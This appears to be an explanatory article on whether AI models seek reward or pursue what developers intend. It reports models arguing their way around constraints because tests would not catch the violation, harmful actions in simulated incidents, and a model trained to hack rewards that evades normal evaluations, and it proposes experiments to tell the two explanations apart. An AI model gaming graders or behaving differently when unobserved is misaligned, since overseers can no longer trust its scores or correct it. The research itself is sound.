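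That last result suggests that an audience affected what the model said, but the incidents are not clear cases of reward-seeking. The models were pursuing their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. It attributes the behaviour to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue. Its audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe.

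Some reasoning in Mythos 5's training did refer to grading. A classifier flagged about 2–3% of training episodes because the model had recognised a constraint and argued its way around it. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests would not detect the violation. The overall rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that its training was consistently rewarding this behaviour.

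Anthropic also described a direct conflict between alignment and usability. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with environments that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a legitimate obstacle made a task impossible. For a second version, it left these environments out and penalised unnecessary questions. This version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, within the usual variation between runs, but employees found it "much more usable", and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the environments a mistake. In a later experiment, training with more of them lowered the average score for biased reasoning to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, from 4.1 for the released model.

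Newer models behave better, but their motives remain unclear. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Models might cheat less because they have better motives, or because they seek reward and expect to be caught.

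Anthropic has also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to hack rewards. In a simplified simulation of another real attack, this model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did so. Yet *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations that the model is misaligned, so good scores on them can be misleading.

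### What would distinguish the two explanations

The explanations make different predictions when a model's beliefs about its grader change but its beliefs about what people want do not.

| Change | If the model is trying to do what people intend | If the model is seeking reward |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the grader rewards dishonesty, while its developer wants honesty | Stays honest | Becomes less honest |
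| It believes nobody will ever grade its work | Takes as much care as before | May behave differently, since it has no grade to aim at |
| Researchers suppress its internal representation of the grader | Changes little | Changes its behaviour and earns less reward |

The second change is hard to make because a capable model may not believe that nobody is watching. Anthropic has tried something close to the third with Claude Fable 5. According to Højmark and colleagues, suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This is evidence that the representation influenced the model, but not that it outweighed the model's concern for users. Suppressing it might also have disrupted other things the model needed for the task.

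A more decisive experiment would combine OpenAI's two studies. Researchers could train three versions of one checkpoint, one with standard reinforcement learning, one with added training on beneficial traits, and one with RLHF on human labels. They would give two copies of each version opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards honesty, while keeping the developer's wishes opposed to what the grader rewards.

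Suppose the standard version of the model breaks its promises 87% of the time when it believes the grader rewards completion and 9% when it believes the grader rewards honesty. If trait training changes what the model is trying to do, the 87% should fall sharply, perhaps to 15%, even though the model still believes that lying would earn a higher grade. If the training only teaches the model that graders reward honesty, it will keep its promises in ordinary tests but break them roughly 87% of the time again once it learns that the grader rewards completion. The same comparison would show whether RLHF on human labels makes a model's behaviour depend more or less on what it believes the grader rewards.

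The researchers would need to repeat the test in both chat and agentic work, since a model might aim to help in one and to get reward in the other. They would also need to check that each version remembered the documents during the task, and that a known reward-seeker given the same documents still showed a large gap. Otherwise a small gap might mean only that the model had forgotten what the grader was supposed to reward.
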